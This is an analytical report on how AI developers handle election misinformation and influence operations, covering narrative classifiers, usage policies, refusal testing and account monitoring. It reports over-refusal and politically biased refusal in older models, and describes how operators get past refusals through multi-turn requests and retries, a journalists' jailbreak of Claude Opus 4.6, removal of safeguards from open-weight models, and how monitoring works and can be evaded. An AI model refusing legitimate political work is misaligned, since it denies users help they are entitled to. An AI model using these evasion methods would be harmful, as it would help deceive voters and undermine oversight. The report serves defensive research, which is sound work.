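Narrative classifiers can recognise at least some new claims within a narrative that is already on the list. The best evidence is the ClimateCheck winner, which used instructions and no training examples. It could not have memorised similar claims from the training set, so its macro F1 of 0.625 reflects an ability to connect unfamiliar claims with general descriptions. In the county, a classifier like this has a reasonable chance of connecting the river story with "elections here are rigged", which a claim matcher would fail to do.

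This evidence has some gaps. Climate myths are old, so the model had probably encountered many of them before anybody gave it the list. Upravitelev and colleagues warn that a model can appear to anticipate a narrative when it is using hindsight. Most tests also hold back texts rather than claims, so an article in the test set may repeat a claim from the training set. A stricter test would keep every text about the river story out of the training data.

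Results for new languages are less consistent. In *NotMyNarrative at SemEval-2025 Task 10*, Faye, Gadek and colleagues (2025) found that multilingual models did better than models for a single language. This suggests that examples in one language can help with another, which is useful when each language has only a few examples of a narrative. But a team that does well in one language can do badly in another. The team that came first in Hindi scored 0.535 there but only 0.033 in Russian, while the best team overall scored 0.518 in Russian and 0.321 in Hindi. These teams had training data in all five languages, so a language with no examples could be harder still.

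Vistak and colleagues provide the most informative study of how a list of narratives applies to a new period. They took a list of pro-Russian narratives that Ukrainian fact-checkers had compiled in 2022 and 2023, and applied it to Telegram messages from December 2024 to February 2026. The list had 26 narratives and 360 narrower entries, but after reading a sample of 412 messages, the labellers added 20 narrower entries, which the team grouped into six new narratives. The old narratives may still have been circulating, but a developer who relied on the original list would have missed the new ones.

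With the updated list, a Gemini model given a few worked examples reached an F1 of 0.82 at detecting whether a message contained any narrative. In a smaller test, methods that compared the wording of messages with descriptions of narratives scored between 0.37 and 0.51. Vistak and colleagues explain that messages often imply a narrative without stating it, so readers need to know the political context. For example, a post that only lists three delayed election results could support the narrative "elections here are rigged" without saying so.

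Lists can also fail when applied to a new kind of speaker. The original CARDS list came from think tanks and blogs, and its creators had to reorganise it before using it on speeches in Congress. The arguments about climate policy needed the most work, because politicians discuss costs and regulations more than temperature records. A list based on propaganda websites might need similar changes to suit the short, casual posts that people ask chatbots to write.

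A classifier with a fixed list of narratives can't identify one that isn't on the list. At best, it can choose "Other". Models did relatively badly on this label in PolyNarrative, where it marked paragraphs that fitted a broad narrative but none of its narrower entries. Nikolaidis and colleagues attribute this to the variety of arguments that "Other" has to cover. The discovery methods can propose new narratives, but the evidence that they work comes from two judges who often disagreed about what was new.

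A developer can add a narrative quickly once someone has noticed it. If the classifier is a general-purpose model with a list of narratives in its instructions, this takes one more sentence and a few examples. Research teams have already worked this way on Dipromats 2024, a dataset of diplomats' tweets in English and Spanish described in *Zero-shot narrative detection in social messaging* (2026). The organisers provided only 102 labelled tweets, about four for each narrative. That was too few for conventional training, so teams relied mainly on instructions and a handful of examples.

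None of these studies directly compares a narrative classifier with a claim matcher. ClimateCheck comes closest because it uses the same claims for fact-checking and for narrative labels, but it tests verification against scientific papers, not matching against known false claims. The Telegram study tried similarity methods like those used in claim matching, but compared messages with narratives instead of earlier claims. There is good reason to expect narrative classifiers to catch more new claims, but a developer can't learn from these studies how many more they would catch or how many extra false alarms they would raise.

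In a fair comparison, both systems would get the same set of old claims and the same new texts. Some of the texts would repeat old claims, some would make new claims that fit old narratives, and some would be legitimate posts on the same topics. The researchers would adjust both systems to the same false-positive rate before counting what each one caught, so that neither could score higher just by flagging more texts.

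### Who writes the list

Every list reflects the people who wrote it. Nikolaidis and colleagues acknowledge that PolyNarrative gives too much weight to narratives that interest media analysts at Western institutions. Piskorski and colleagues give a similar warning about the SemEval data. The Telegram study relies on Ukrainian fact-checkers, who know Russian propaganda well but are citizens of a country at war with Russia. That affects which narratives they think to list, though it doesn't make their entries wrong.

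PolyNarrative isn't entirely one-sided. It includes "Overpraising the West", and its most common climate narrative is "Amplifying Climate Fears", which most climate sceptics would want listed. But it has no entry for praise of Ukraine to match "Praise of Russia". A classifier based on this list would be less likely to detect an influence operation favouring Ukraine, which could be just as deceptive as one favouring Russia.

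A list can also affect political parties very differently, even if the classifier makes no mistakes. Coan and colleagues counted 6,351 speeches to Congress by Republicans between 1994 and 2023 that argued climate solutions won't work, compared with 414 by Democrats. The most common theme, that solutions increase costs, made up about a third of all the contrarian claims. These politicians spoke openly, under their own names. The difference between the parties is a finding in a study of political debate, but if an AI developer used the same classifier to decide which speeches a model should help write, most of the refusals would go to Republicans.

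Including narratives from all sides can reduce this bias. Dipromats listed up to six narratives each for China, Russia, the European Union and the United States. A developer could do the same for political parties and, before using the list, ask people from each party to review it. But each added narrative also puts more sincere speakers at risk of being flagged by the classifier.

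## Deciding which requests a model should refuse

If a classifier only sends a text to a human reviewer, the reviewer can correct a mistake before it affects anyone. A refusal takes effect at once, because the user doesn't get the text.

### From a written policy to a refusal

Refusals begin with a usage policy, which developers write for people rather than models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists what users may not do with Claude, and the company has to turn that list into model behaviour. During training, Anthropic rewards Claude for responses that reflect chosen values and traits, such as discussing different political viewpoints in equal depth. The system prompt repeats the instructions on political neutrality in every conversation on Claude.ai, and classifiers check for violations that the model misses.

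Some users don't encounter all of these layers. Businesses can use Claude through an API, which lets their own software send it requests, and those requests may not include Anthropic's system prompt. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. A refusal rate measured in one setting may therefore not hold in the other.

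Claude's refusals don't exactly match Anthropic's policy. Anthropic forbids hiding who is paying for a political message, but someone who asks Claude to write the message has no reason to mention the sponsor. Claude can also refuse things the policy allows. Anthropic tells users that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

A model usually sees only one conversation, so it can't check what users say about themselves. Someone who claims to be a political scientist may be one, or may have learned that saying so makes the model more likely to help. Anthropic lets specialists in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards, but its policy lists no similar programme for people who study elections. OpenAI grants some partners exceptions case by case, but that won't help a student who needs an answer within days.

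### What the policies forbid

Anthropic's policy prohibits "false or misleading information in political and electoral contexts", including statements about candidates, voting procedures and election security. The word "misleading" makes the ban broader than a list of false claims. It could cover a request to caption the real photograph of staff burning blank ballots in a way that implies the ballots held votes.

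Anthropic's usage policy also prohibits "conspiratorial narratives meant to target a specific group, individual, or entity". Neither OpenAI nor Google forbids narratives by name in its usage policy. Anthropic's rule is fairly narrow: a general complaint that elections are rigged might not break it, but a story about a secret plot by a county election office probably would. The rule isn't explicitly limited to false stories, so it might also cover accurate accounts of officials who did conspire.

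Anthropic's longest list of rules on influence operations is about deception. It forbids fake people, news outlets and organisations that mislead audiences about where a message comes from or "how widely a view is held". It also forbids hidden sponsorship, networks of supposedly independent websites, and attempts to place such websites where search engines and chatbots will find them. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says most of these rules were previously scattered across several sections. The company gathered them into one after state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites.

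Over the same period, Anthropic relaxed its limits on open political advocacy. *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) describes an earlier policy that barred everyone from using Claude to promote a specific candidate, party or issue. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), the company dropped its blanket limits on political content because they also blocked legitimate research, civic education and political writing. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that in November 2026 the company also removed a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting.

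OpenAI restricts advocacy more tightly, but based on its scale rather than its viewpoint. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit "political campaigning", which its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines as producing or distributing scaled messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A candidate can get help from ChatGPT with a speech she will give herself, and her staff can use it to brainstorm "narrative themes" for her. They can't have it write campaign emails, even if a person reviews each one before it goes out. OpenAI wants to give society more time to adapt to AI, but its rule also blocks accurate emails that a campaign would have signed with its own name.

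OpenAI also prohibits "demobilization", which its policy doesn't define. Anthropic's corresponding rule covers only efforts to discourage voting through deception or intimidation, so it doesn't prohibit sincerely arguing that neither candidate deserves a vote. It is less clear whether OpenAI's rule allows this. If OpenAI applied its rule to honest calls to abstain, it would in effect be banning a narrative.

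OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes an alternative to refusing requests for images that depict election interference or might discourage voting. ChatGPT draws a cartoon instead of a realistic image, so that people are less likely to mistake the scene for evidence. A user can still get a picture of burning ballots for a satirical poster, but would have trouble passing it off as a photograph.

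Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids misleading claims about "governmental or democratic processes", undisclosed impersonation, and passing off AI content as solely human work. Each rule applies only to people who act "in order to deceive". Google may also make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work. Both provisions are meant to protect legitimate users, but they depend on the user's intentions, which a model has to guess.

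The table sorts the three companies' rules on elections and influence operations by what they target.

| Developer | False or misleading claims | Viewpoints or narratives | Deception about the source | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | False or misleading information about elections, health and science | "Conspiratorial narratives" that target someone | Fake people and outlets, hidden sponsors, networks posing as independent sources | Automated calls or messages that hide their artificial origin |
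| OpenAI | No separate rule, though "deceit" and "election interference" could cover some cases | Possibly "demobilization" | Impersonation, fake endorsements, fake voter letters | Scaled campaign messages, even if honest |
| Google | Misleading claims about democratic processes, if meant to deceive | None | Impersonation and false claims of human authorship, if meant to deceive | Spam |

Other developers publish less detail. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, notes that Meta's policy for its Llama models prohibits the "creation or promotion of disinformation", which could mean false claims, deceptive campaigns or both. Bernard found no clear election policy at Elon Musk's company xAI as of June 2026.

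### Six requests about election fraud

A simplified example makes it easier to see how these kinds of rule differ. Suppose a developer can give a model only one of three rules:

- **Claim rule:** Refuse to assert anything that fact-checkers have found false.
- **Narrative rule:** Refuse to write text that supports the message "elections here are rigged".
- **Deception rule:** Refuse to write text that would mislead readers about who is speaking or how many people agree.

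The table applies each rule to six requests. The second column gives the response that the developer should want.

| Request | Best response | Claim rule | Narrative rule | Deception rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scholar wants a summary of rumours about fraud in the county | Help | Allows it, unless the model confuses describing a rumour with asserting it | Allows it, unless the model confuses the topic with the narrative | Allows it |
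| A resident wants a signed op-ed arguing that fraud is too easy and voters should show identification | Help | Allows it | Wrongly blocks it | Allows it |
| A user wants a report from an invented local newspaper about voting machines dumped in the river | Refuse | Wrongly allows it, because nobody has checked the story | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| A user wants fifty posts by invented voters who say they no longer trust the count | Refuse | Wrongly allows them, because they express only feelings | Blocks them | Blocks them |
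| A humour site wants a labelled satire in which staff burn ballots to heat their office | Help | Wrongly blocks it if the model takes the joke literally | Wrongly blocks it | Allows it |
| A trainer wants twenty false posts for a class of fact-checkers | Help, with precautions | Wrongly blocks them | Wrongly blocks them | May wrongly block them, because the speakers are invented |

The claim rule lets through the two requests that the developer should most want to stop, and it blocks the trainer, who needs false claims to do her job. But if the resident's op-ed contained one false statement, the model could leave out that statement and still help with the rest.

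The narrative rule blocks both deceptive requests, but it also blocks a citizen's request for help arguing for a change in the law. A more careful version might treat "fraud is too easy" and "elections here are rigged" as different messages, but the model would then have to make the kind of distinction that human labellers often disagreed about in the datasets. The rule would also allow a request for fifty posts in which invented voters praise the vote count.

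The deception rule works best here, partly because both harmful requests involve a lie about who is speaking. It would not stop a man who posts the wrong polling date under his own name. Only the claim rule would, so a developer has good reason to combine a deception rule with a short list of claims about voting procedures.

The table also assumes that users reveal their plans. An operator could leave out the name of the fake newspaper, or ask for one post at a time in the voice of a frustrated voter. People often want help writing in the first person, so the model would normally write these posts. The narrative rule would still block them all, which is an advantage when operators hide their plans, but it would also block the same post for every sincere resident who asked for it.

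The trainer's request is the hardest because an influence operator could use the same text. The model could set the posts in a fictional county and label each one as an exercise, which would make them less useful as fakes with little loss to the trainer's students. OpenAI's cartoons rely on the same idea. But words are easier to alter than pictures, and an operator could delete the labels and change the place names in a few minutes. The label on the satire could be deleted just as easily.

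The companies' actual policies handle some of these cases better than a single rule would. Anthropic's rules on fake personas exempt "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction", and Google's educational exception could cover the trainer. Under OpenAI's limit on scaled messaging, a model can act on the number of posts requested, such as fifty, even if the user doesn't say who will publish them. But when the posts support a candidate or ballot measure, the limit also stops fifty real supporters from getting accurate posts to publish under their own names.

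### How well models refuse

Developers test refusals by sending a model requests and grading its answers. In April 2026, Anthropic reported results from a test with 300 harmful and 300 legitimate election requests. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, or all but one. The combined score doesn't show whether Sonnet wrote something harmful or refused a legitimate request.

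These are excellent scores, but 300 legitimate requests can't rule out a small false-positive rate. A model that wrongly refused 1% of such requests would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of refusing none of the 300:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Wrongly refusing even 1% of legitimate election requests could matter, because real misuse is so rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, and about 0.002% contained requests that broke the election rules. That is roughly 250 election conversations for every violation, so a model that wrongly refused 1% of the legitimate ones would turn away two or three innocent users for each violator. The number of violations is uncertain, since 0.002% of 250,000 is only five conversations, and the count might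 not include operators who hid the purpose of their requests.

Many real questions are also easier than test prompts. Hardly any model would refuse to explain how to register to vote, so the actual error rate may be much lower than 1%. But mistakes affect more people as Election Day approaches. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting, about ten times the share in the earlier sample. Anthropic found that misuse remained rare.

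Models did worse in longer conversations. Anthropic simulated influence operators who worked towards their goal step by step, as real ones might. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in 94% of these tests and Sonnet 4.6 in 90%. An operator can also try again after a refusal. If attempts were independent, someone who made five would succeed at least once 27% of the time against Opus and 41% of the time against Sonnet:

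1 − 0.94⁵ ≈ 0.27

1 − 0.90⁵ ≈ 0.41

Real attempts aren't independent, because a trick that fails once will often fail again, and a persistent user may learn from each refusal. Anthropic also adds its system prompt and monitoring when it deploys the models. The calculation still shows why a 94% refusal rate protects less against a determined operator than it seems to.

Newer models haven't improved steadily. In a new set of multi-turn election tests that Anthropic introduced for Opus 5, the model gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released that September, reports that the model got worse at handling multi-turn conversations about influence operations. It scored slightly below Opus 5 on the election tests, but within the margin of error, and it rarely refused harmless requests. Developers can't assume that a more capable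 model will also be better at refusing, so they have to repeat the tests for each release.

Anthropic also tests whether a model can run an influence operation by itself. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the method, describes a simulated social media platform where the model must deal with moderators and with users who push back. One scenario is a fake grassroots campaign to suppress voting. Anthropic measures what a model is capable of by using a version with less safety training, which seldom refuses.

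In the April results, only Opus 4.7 and the more powerful Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks when run without safeguards. They would still have needed substantial human direction to run a real campaign. With their normal training and safeguards, the latest models refused nearly every task. By September, the version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training was more capable at these tasks than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. As models improve, each failure to refuse could give an operator more help.

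A fully autonomous campaign may be easier to refuse than the requests in the county example. The model is given the whole plan, including instructions to create fake accounts, so the purpose of the text is clear.

Anthropic designed and graded all these tests itself, so outside checks are valuable. *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that journalists got the older Opus 4.6 to produce a plan for a covert campaign to discourage Americans from voting. One success shows that the refusals could fail, but not how often they did, and the result may not apply to later models.

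Earlier academic work found that models refused much less often. DisElect, a British test set from 2024, contained 2,200 malicious election prompts and 50 harmless ones. Most of the 13 models tested complied with the malicious prompts. The few that refused them also refused harmless requests about elections, and were more likely to refuse to write from a right-wing perspective. Those models are now obsolete, but the result shows that a model with a high refusal rate can also be over-blocking harmless requests and refusing in a politically biased way.

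None of these tests isolates whether a model refuses a request because of its narrative. In Anthropic's paired prompts, requests for election misinformation differ from requests for campaign material in several ways, including truthfulness and purpose, so a model could get every answer right without using the narrative. Anthropic's separate test of political even-handedness, on which Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%, compares opposing viewpoints. But it measures how fairly a model engages with political views, not how it decides whether someone is planning a deceptive campaign.

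A better test would vary the narrative and the deception separately. Researchers could ask a model to invent fifty voters who distrust the county's count and fifty who praise it, then ask for a signed op-ed on each side. A model that refuses because of deception would refuse both requests for voters and write both op-eds. If it refused only the request for voters who distrust the count, or wrote only the op-ed praising it, the narrative must be affecting its decisions.

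## Monitoring accounts for coordinated campaigns

Influence operators often ask a model for things that would be harmless from anyone else, such as a translation or help with a website. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of threat activity in this "gray zone", where a request could be innocent or abusive depending on its context. A model that sees only the request has little reason to refuse it. Investigators have more evidence because they can look at the account's other requests and what later appears online.

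### How investigators find a campaign

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators look into suspicious activity, work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, identify who is behind it. Anthropic then bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its classifiers and policies, and sometimes shares the findings with governments, partners and the public.

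Classifiers provide some leads, and hierarchical summarisation can reveal actions that are harmful only when taken together. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers.

The summaries of single exchanges are short, so hundreds fit into one prompt. A model uses them to describe the account's overall activity, rate its potential for harm and cite the most telling exchanges. A human reviewer reads the cited exchanges and a random sample of the others. In the county example, a model that read 200 summaries together could detect that one account was inventing all the residents.

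Anthropic staff judged 96% of the summaries of single exchanges accurate enough to decide whether an exchange was harmful. The team found it harder to measure the quality of the account-level summaries, which matter more for influence operations. But the system can catch some kinds of misuse that its instructions don't specifically mention. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

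An operator can also spread a campaign across accounts. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that groups similar conversations from many users. The system helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. Anthropic later combined Clio with hierarchical summarisation and classifiers to investigate an operation that sold political influence to several clients.

AI companies get some leads on coordinated campaigns from outside. Anthropic credits tips in two of the nine influence operations described in its September 2026 report on misuse. One tip came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, and the other from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an investigation into fake African news pages that began with a lead from Meta.

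To identify the people responsible, investigators combine an account's prompts with public evidence such as website registrations. Operators sometimes reveal their affiliations in prompts. Three Iranian operators, for example, hid their location from Anthropic but repeatedly told Claude their institutions and roles. Prompts can also connect posts that look unrelated. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) quotes OpenAI saying it could not have linked one campaign's tweets to its web articles without seeing how the operators used AI.

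After banning accounts, the developer can share indicators, such as web domains and account names, so that other companies can search for them on their own systems. Anthropic also builds new detections around an operation's "behavioral signature", because banned operators often come back.

### Measuring how far a campaign spread

Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, now an investigator at OpenAI, devised in 2020. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* defines six categories:

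| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

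An operation can reach a high category without a large audience. OpenAI found a network defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. Its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, but some regional news sites published its articles, so OpenAI placed it at the low end of Category Four. The Russian propaganda network Rybar has 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. OpenAI put an operation linked to Rybar in Category Three because it saw no mainstream news outlets amplifying the content.

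The Rybar case also suggests that a post's text has little to do with how far it spreads. One prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 on an account with 827.

The scale works less well for operations that don't need a wide audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes a framework that also covers relationship-building and joining communities. The scale also doesn't measure persuasion. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, notes that questions remain about whether AI-assisted foreign campaigns influence public opinion at all.

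### Operators who change their message

LKM Company, a French advertising agency, ran about 70 websites that posed as independent local newsrooms. The articles carried the bylines of invented journalists, matching X accounts promoted them, and more than 250 other fake accounts posted comments. Anthropic counted at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The agency used Claude to write some from scratch and to rewrite real news stories with a political slant. It sometimes slanted the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences, or added politics to a story that had none.

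Anthropic concluded that the slant depended on who was paying, but could not confirm who the clients were. The most consistent theme it describes is support for the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo, found in 318 articles, or 3.6% of the total. Even a perfect classifier for that narrative would have left more than 96% of the articles unflagged, although those it flagged might have led an investigator to the rest.

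The agency's politics varied much more than its requests, which specified the same output format, exact character limits and three or four links to other pages on the site. On 11 September 2025, the websites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two because most of the content attracted little attention from real people.

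A marketer in Kenya worked in a similar way on a smaller scale, asking Claude for batches of exactly 50 posts that would look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others said the opposition coalition was breaking apart before the 2027 election. The marketer used the same template, word for word, to produce fake grassroots posts for retail brands.

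A developer could hardly treat praise for a minister who kept prices down as suspicious, because doing so would flag sincere government supporters and still miss the marketer's posts for shops. The marketer had chosen the messages before using Claude, and mainly wanted volume and a natural tone. Anthropic rated this operation Category One, the lowest level.

### Operators with a fixed message

The operator behind a Russian campaign in the Central African Republic was much more consistent. This person used Claude to produce daily content for Radio Lengo Songo, a station in the capital, and gave Claude talking points to include. Most of the content Anthropic sampled supported the country's government and Wagner, and attacked France and the opposition. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four because the station broadcast the content daily and local news outlets carried it.

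A narrative classifier would probably have detected this line, but most of the scripts looked like the work of a local journalist, and a journalist who sincerely criticised France could have written similar text. The rest of the account's activity was more revealing, because the operator used Claude to draft employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the president and to Russia, and to score staff on their articles. The operator also forged government documents.

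In another case, Anthropic linked an account to officials of the United Arab Emirates with high confidence. The operator gave Claude a standing doctrine file that described the mission as "a coordinated transatlantic and regional operation to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally", and Claude received the same mission across hundreds of sessions. The operator also ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and set up a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one.

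A classifier could easily recognise the narrative in the doctrine file. It would have more trouble with the testimony the operator wrote for two people to read at the UN Human Rights Council. The speeches purported to come from independent witnesses to the war in Sudan, and the operator made sure that neither mentioned the UAE, so a sincere witness might give much the same speech. Anthropic rated the operation Category Three. It is unclear how far the testimony got. Anthropic's overview of trends describes ghost-written testimony delivered at a live council session, but in the case study Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience.

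The Bangladeshi operator who rotated through 29 accounts used a program that asked Claude for 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 image-generator prompts each time. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. The operator, who wrote that "no one knows the news is fake," planned to use them in livestreams for rural supporters of the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024.

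Fact-checkers couldn't have kept up with a program that invented new stories in every batch. But the stories always favoured the Awami League and often accused its opponents of being foreign agents, so a narrative classifier might have caught many of them. The fixed batches were an even clearer sign of a coordinated campaign. Anthropic rated this operation Category Three after finding matching videos on several platforms.

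### A think tank filled with copied research

In August 2026, OpenAI exposed the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert institute. Of 36 articles sampled from its website, 34 were copied. One came from the Migration Policy Institute, a real research organisation, but the website credited it to an Australian professor of food science. The article itself contains nothing that a claim-level or narrative-level safeguard should flag.

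OpenAI found that its models had not generated the website's articles, so a safeguard on those models would not have detected them. The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the site, including some for accounts that posed as ordinary people, and told it to hide any signs that they were Russian. One operator also wrote German posts attacking Ukraine and the European Union, which a list of pro-Russian narratives would probably have covered. The website's "sovereignty index", which favoured Russia, would have matched such a list too, but OpenAI's models had not produced its country reports. OpenAI found the website by following the posts, and rated the operation at the low end of Category Three.

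The institute rejects OpenAI's account. It describes the site as a library "with full source attribution", according to The Jerusalem Post. It also argues that other people's use of its work doesn't prove that it cooperated with them, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*.

Independent checks support OpenAI's account of the false attributions. One professor on the institute's list of experts told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she had no association with it, and other people on the list had died before it existed. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt reports that three current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had never heard of the institute. Brandt also reports that Meta disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram after reviewing information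 from OpenAI.

These checks don't establish who runs the institute. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented it, but couldn't determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. There is therefore stronger evidence that Russian operators covertly promoted the institute than that they controlled it.

### Which signals would have caught them?

The ratings in this table are this report's analysis of the published cases, not test results from Anthropic or OpenAI. They assume a safeguard could read everything the operator asked the model to write.

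| Operation | Individual claims | Narratives | Behavioural signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency | Mostly no, because many articles were slanted versions of real news | Weak, because the message changed with the audience | Yes: invented journalists and a uniform format for about 70 sites |
| Kenyan marketer | Mostly no, because many posts were praise or political commentary | Unlikely, because ordinary supporters say the same things | Yes: batches of 50 posts designed to look spontaneous |
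| Russian-run radio content | Some, if fact-checkers had already examined the fabrications | Yes, but sincere critics of France could match too | Yes: forged documents and hidden foreign control |
| UAE-linked operation | Little, because much of the work was planning and advocacy | Yes for the doctrine file, less so for the testimony | Yes: fake influencers and a copied organisation |
| Bangladeshi fake news | Mostly no, because the stories were new | Probably, because the party line never changed | Yes: automated batches across 29 accounts |
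| International Burke Institute | Mostly no, because the posts promoted real research | In part, mainly the German posts | Yes: hidden origins and accounts posing as ordinary people |

Behavioural signals do best in all six cases, but this is partly true by definition. Developers define influence operations by their deception, so any confirmed case will include deceptive behaviour. Patterns are also easy to recognise after investigators have explained them. The table doesn't show how early a monitoring system would have detected each operation, or how many innocent accounts it would have flagged.

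Behavioural signals can also be too specific. If the Bangladeshi operator rewrote the program, a detector that looks for the old output format could fail. A narrative classifier might still recognise the stories, since the operator would presumably still support the same party. A signature based on one program's format generalises about as badly as a list of known claims. More general signals, such as one person writing posts under many invented names, should stay useful for longer.

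### How narratives help an investigation

Narratives help investigators connect accounts they already suspect. Anthropic found several operators promoting the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. Their accounts did not share infrastructure or visibly coordinate, but they used the same tactics, and one operator had loaded the group's founding doctrine into Claude's memory for others to reuse. The operators' posts often replaced the Iranian protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with "Woman, Resistance, Freedom".

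An unusual slogan like this gives investigators a reason to compare two accounts, but it isn't enough to justify a ban, because sincere supporters of the group may use it too. The operators had also impersonated a real activist and talked with his contacts in Iran, which is wrong whatever slogan they used.

A recurring set of arguments also helped OpenAI recognise a Chinese campaign. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. The plan included attacks over immigration, the cost of living, alleged far-right links and American tariffs. Later that month, the user asked ChatGPT to edit a progress report that covered the same topics. OpenAI concluded that the campaign had gone ahead without its model and then used a hashtag from the report to find matching posts online.

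Investigators can only look for narratives they know about. Before the Rudnev case, few developers would have listed "the alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina is innocent". The network also published general news about Argentina, which would not have matched any listed narrative. Its operators were easier to identify by their shared instructions, which required each fake account to post 20 times a day.

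### Why published cases favour behaviour

Developers can report only the operations they find. If their monitoring is better at noticing bulk production than quiet persuasion, their reports will make bulk production look more common than it is. Let p be the share of operations that use bulk production, a the chance of catching one of these, and b the chance of catching a quieter operation. Then:

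Share of bulk operations among those caught = pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

Suppose half of all influence operations use bulk production, and monitoring catches 80% of those but only 10% of the others. Bulk operations would then make up about 89% of the published cases, and a reader could easily but wrongly conclude that nearly all operations use bulk production.

Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as especially notable or novel and warns that they aren't typical misuse. A list of confirmed operations also leaves out the accounts that investigators cleared, so nobody can calculate a false-positive rate from it.

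Tips partly make up for what a developer's own monitoring misses. Anthropic learned of the radio operation from people who were investigating Wagner, not from an unusual pattern of requests. But outside researchers miss things too. Current methods for finding coordinated accounts look for similar text, duplicated content and matching timing, according to *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026). The paper also warns that coordinated patterns don't always come from manipulation. For example, fans of a football club may all post the same hashtag within a minute of a goal.

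Research datasets can also contain mislabeled accounts. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024) compares accounts from known operations with control accounts that posted about similar topics. Some of the controls may belong to undetected operations. If a detector correctly flags one of them, the test counts the result as a false positive.

Studies that don't rely on AI developers' logs are therefore useful. In *Cheap Tricks*, a study of nine ongoing operations by the social media analytics company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) report that AI has let these campaigns produce content faster and at larger scale. This supports monitoring for bulk production, though it doesn't show how many quieter campaigns both Graphika and AI developers have missed.

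Language models also weaken some of the signals that social media companies rely on. *TeleTwin* (2026) gives the example of many accounts pushing the same content into a trending topic at once, a pattern that operators can now easily avoid. If 50 accounts post differently worded messages, a platform may not see that the accounts are connected. An AI developer that received a single request for all 50 messages could notice the connection much more easily.

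Sometimes even the developer sees little of a campaign's propaganda. In October 2026, OpenAI reported on a Russian operation behind a fake research centre in Latin America, the first operation it had disrupted that it rated Category Five. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior, and that OpenAI usually didn't see them create campaign content. A safeguard that checked only for propaganda could have missed most of that activity.

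### Models that developers can't monitor

Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, and run it on their own computers. The developer then receives no prompts to check and has no account to ban. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that the developer can't recall the model either. Refusals trained into the model may work at first, but people can remove them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

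The Chinese user whose plan ChatGPT refused described teams that ran models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 locally, and claimed that 300 people in one province worked on influence operations. OpenAI could not confirm the claim about the models, but ChatGPT's refusal didn't stop the campaign against Takaichi.

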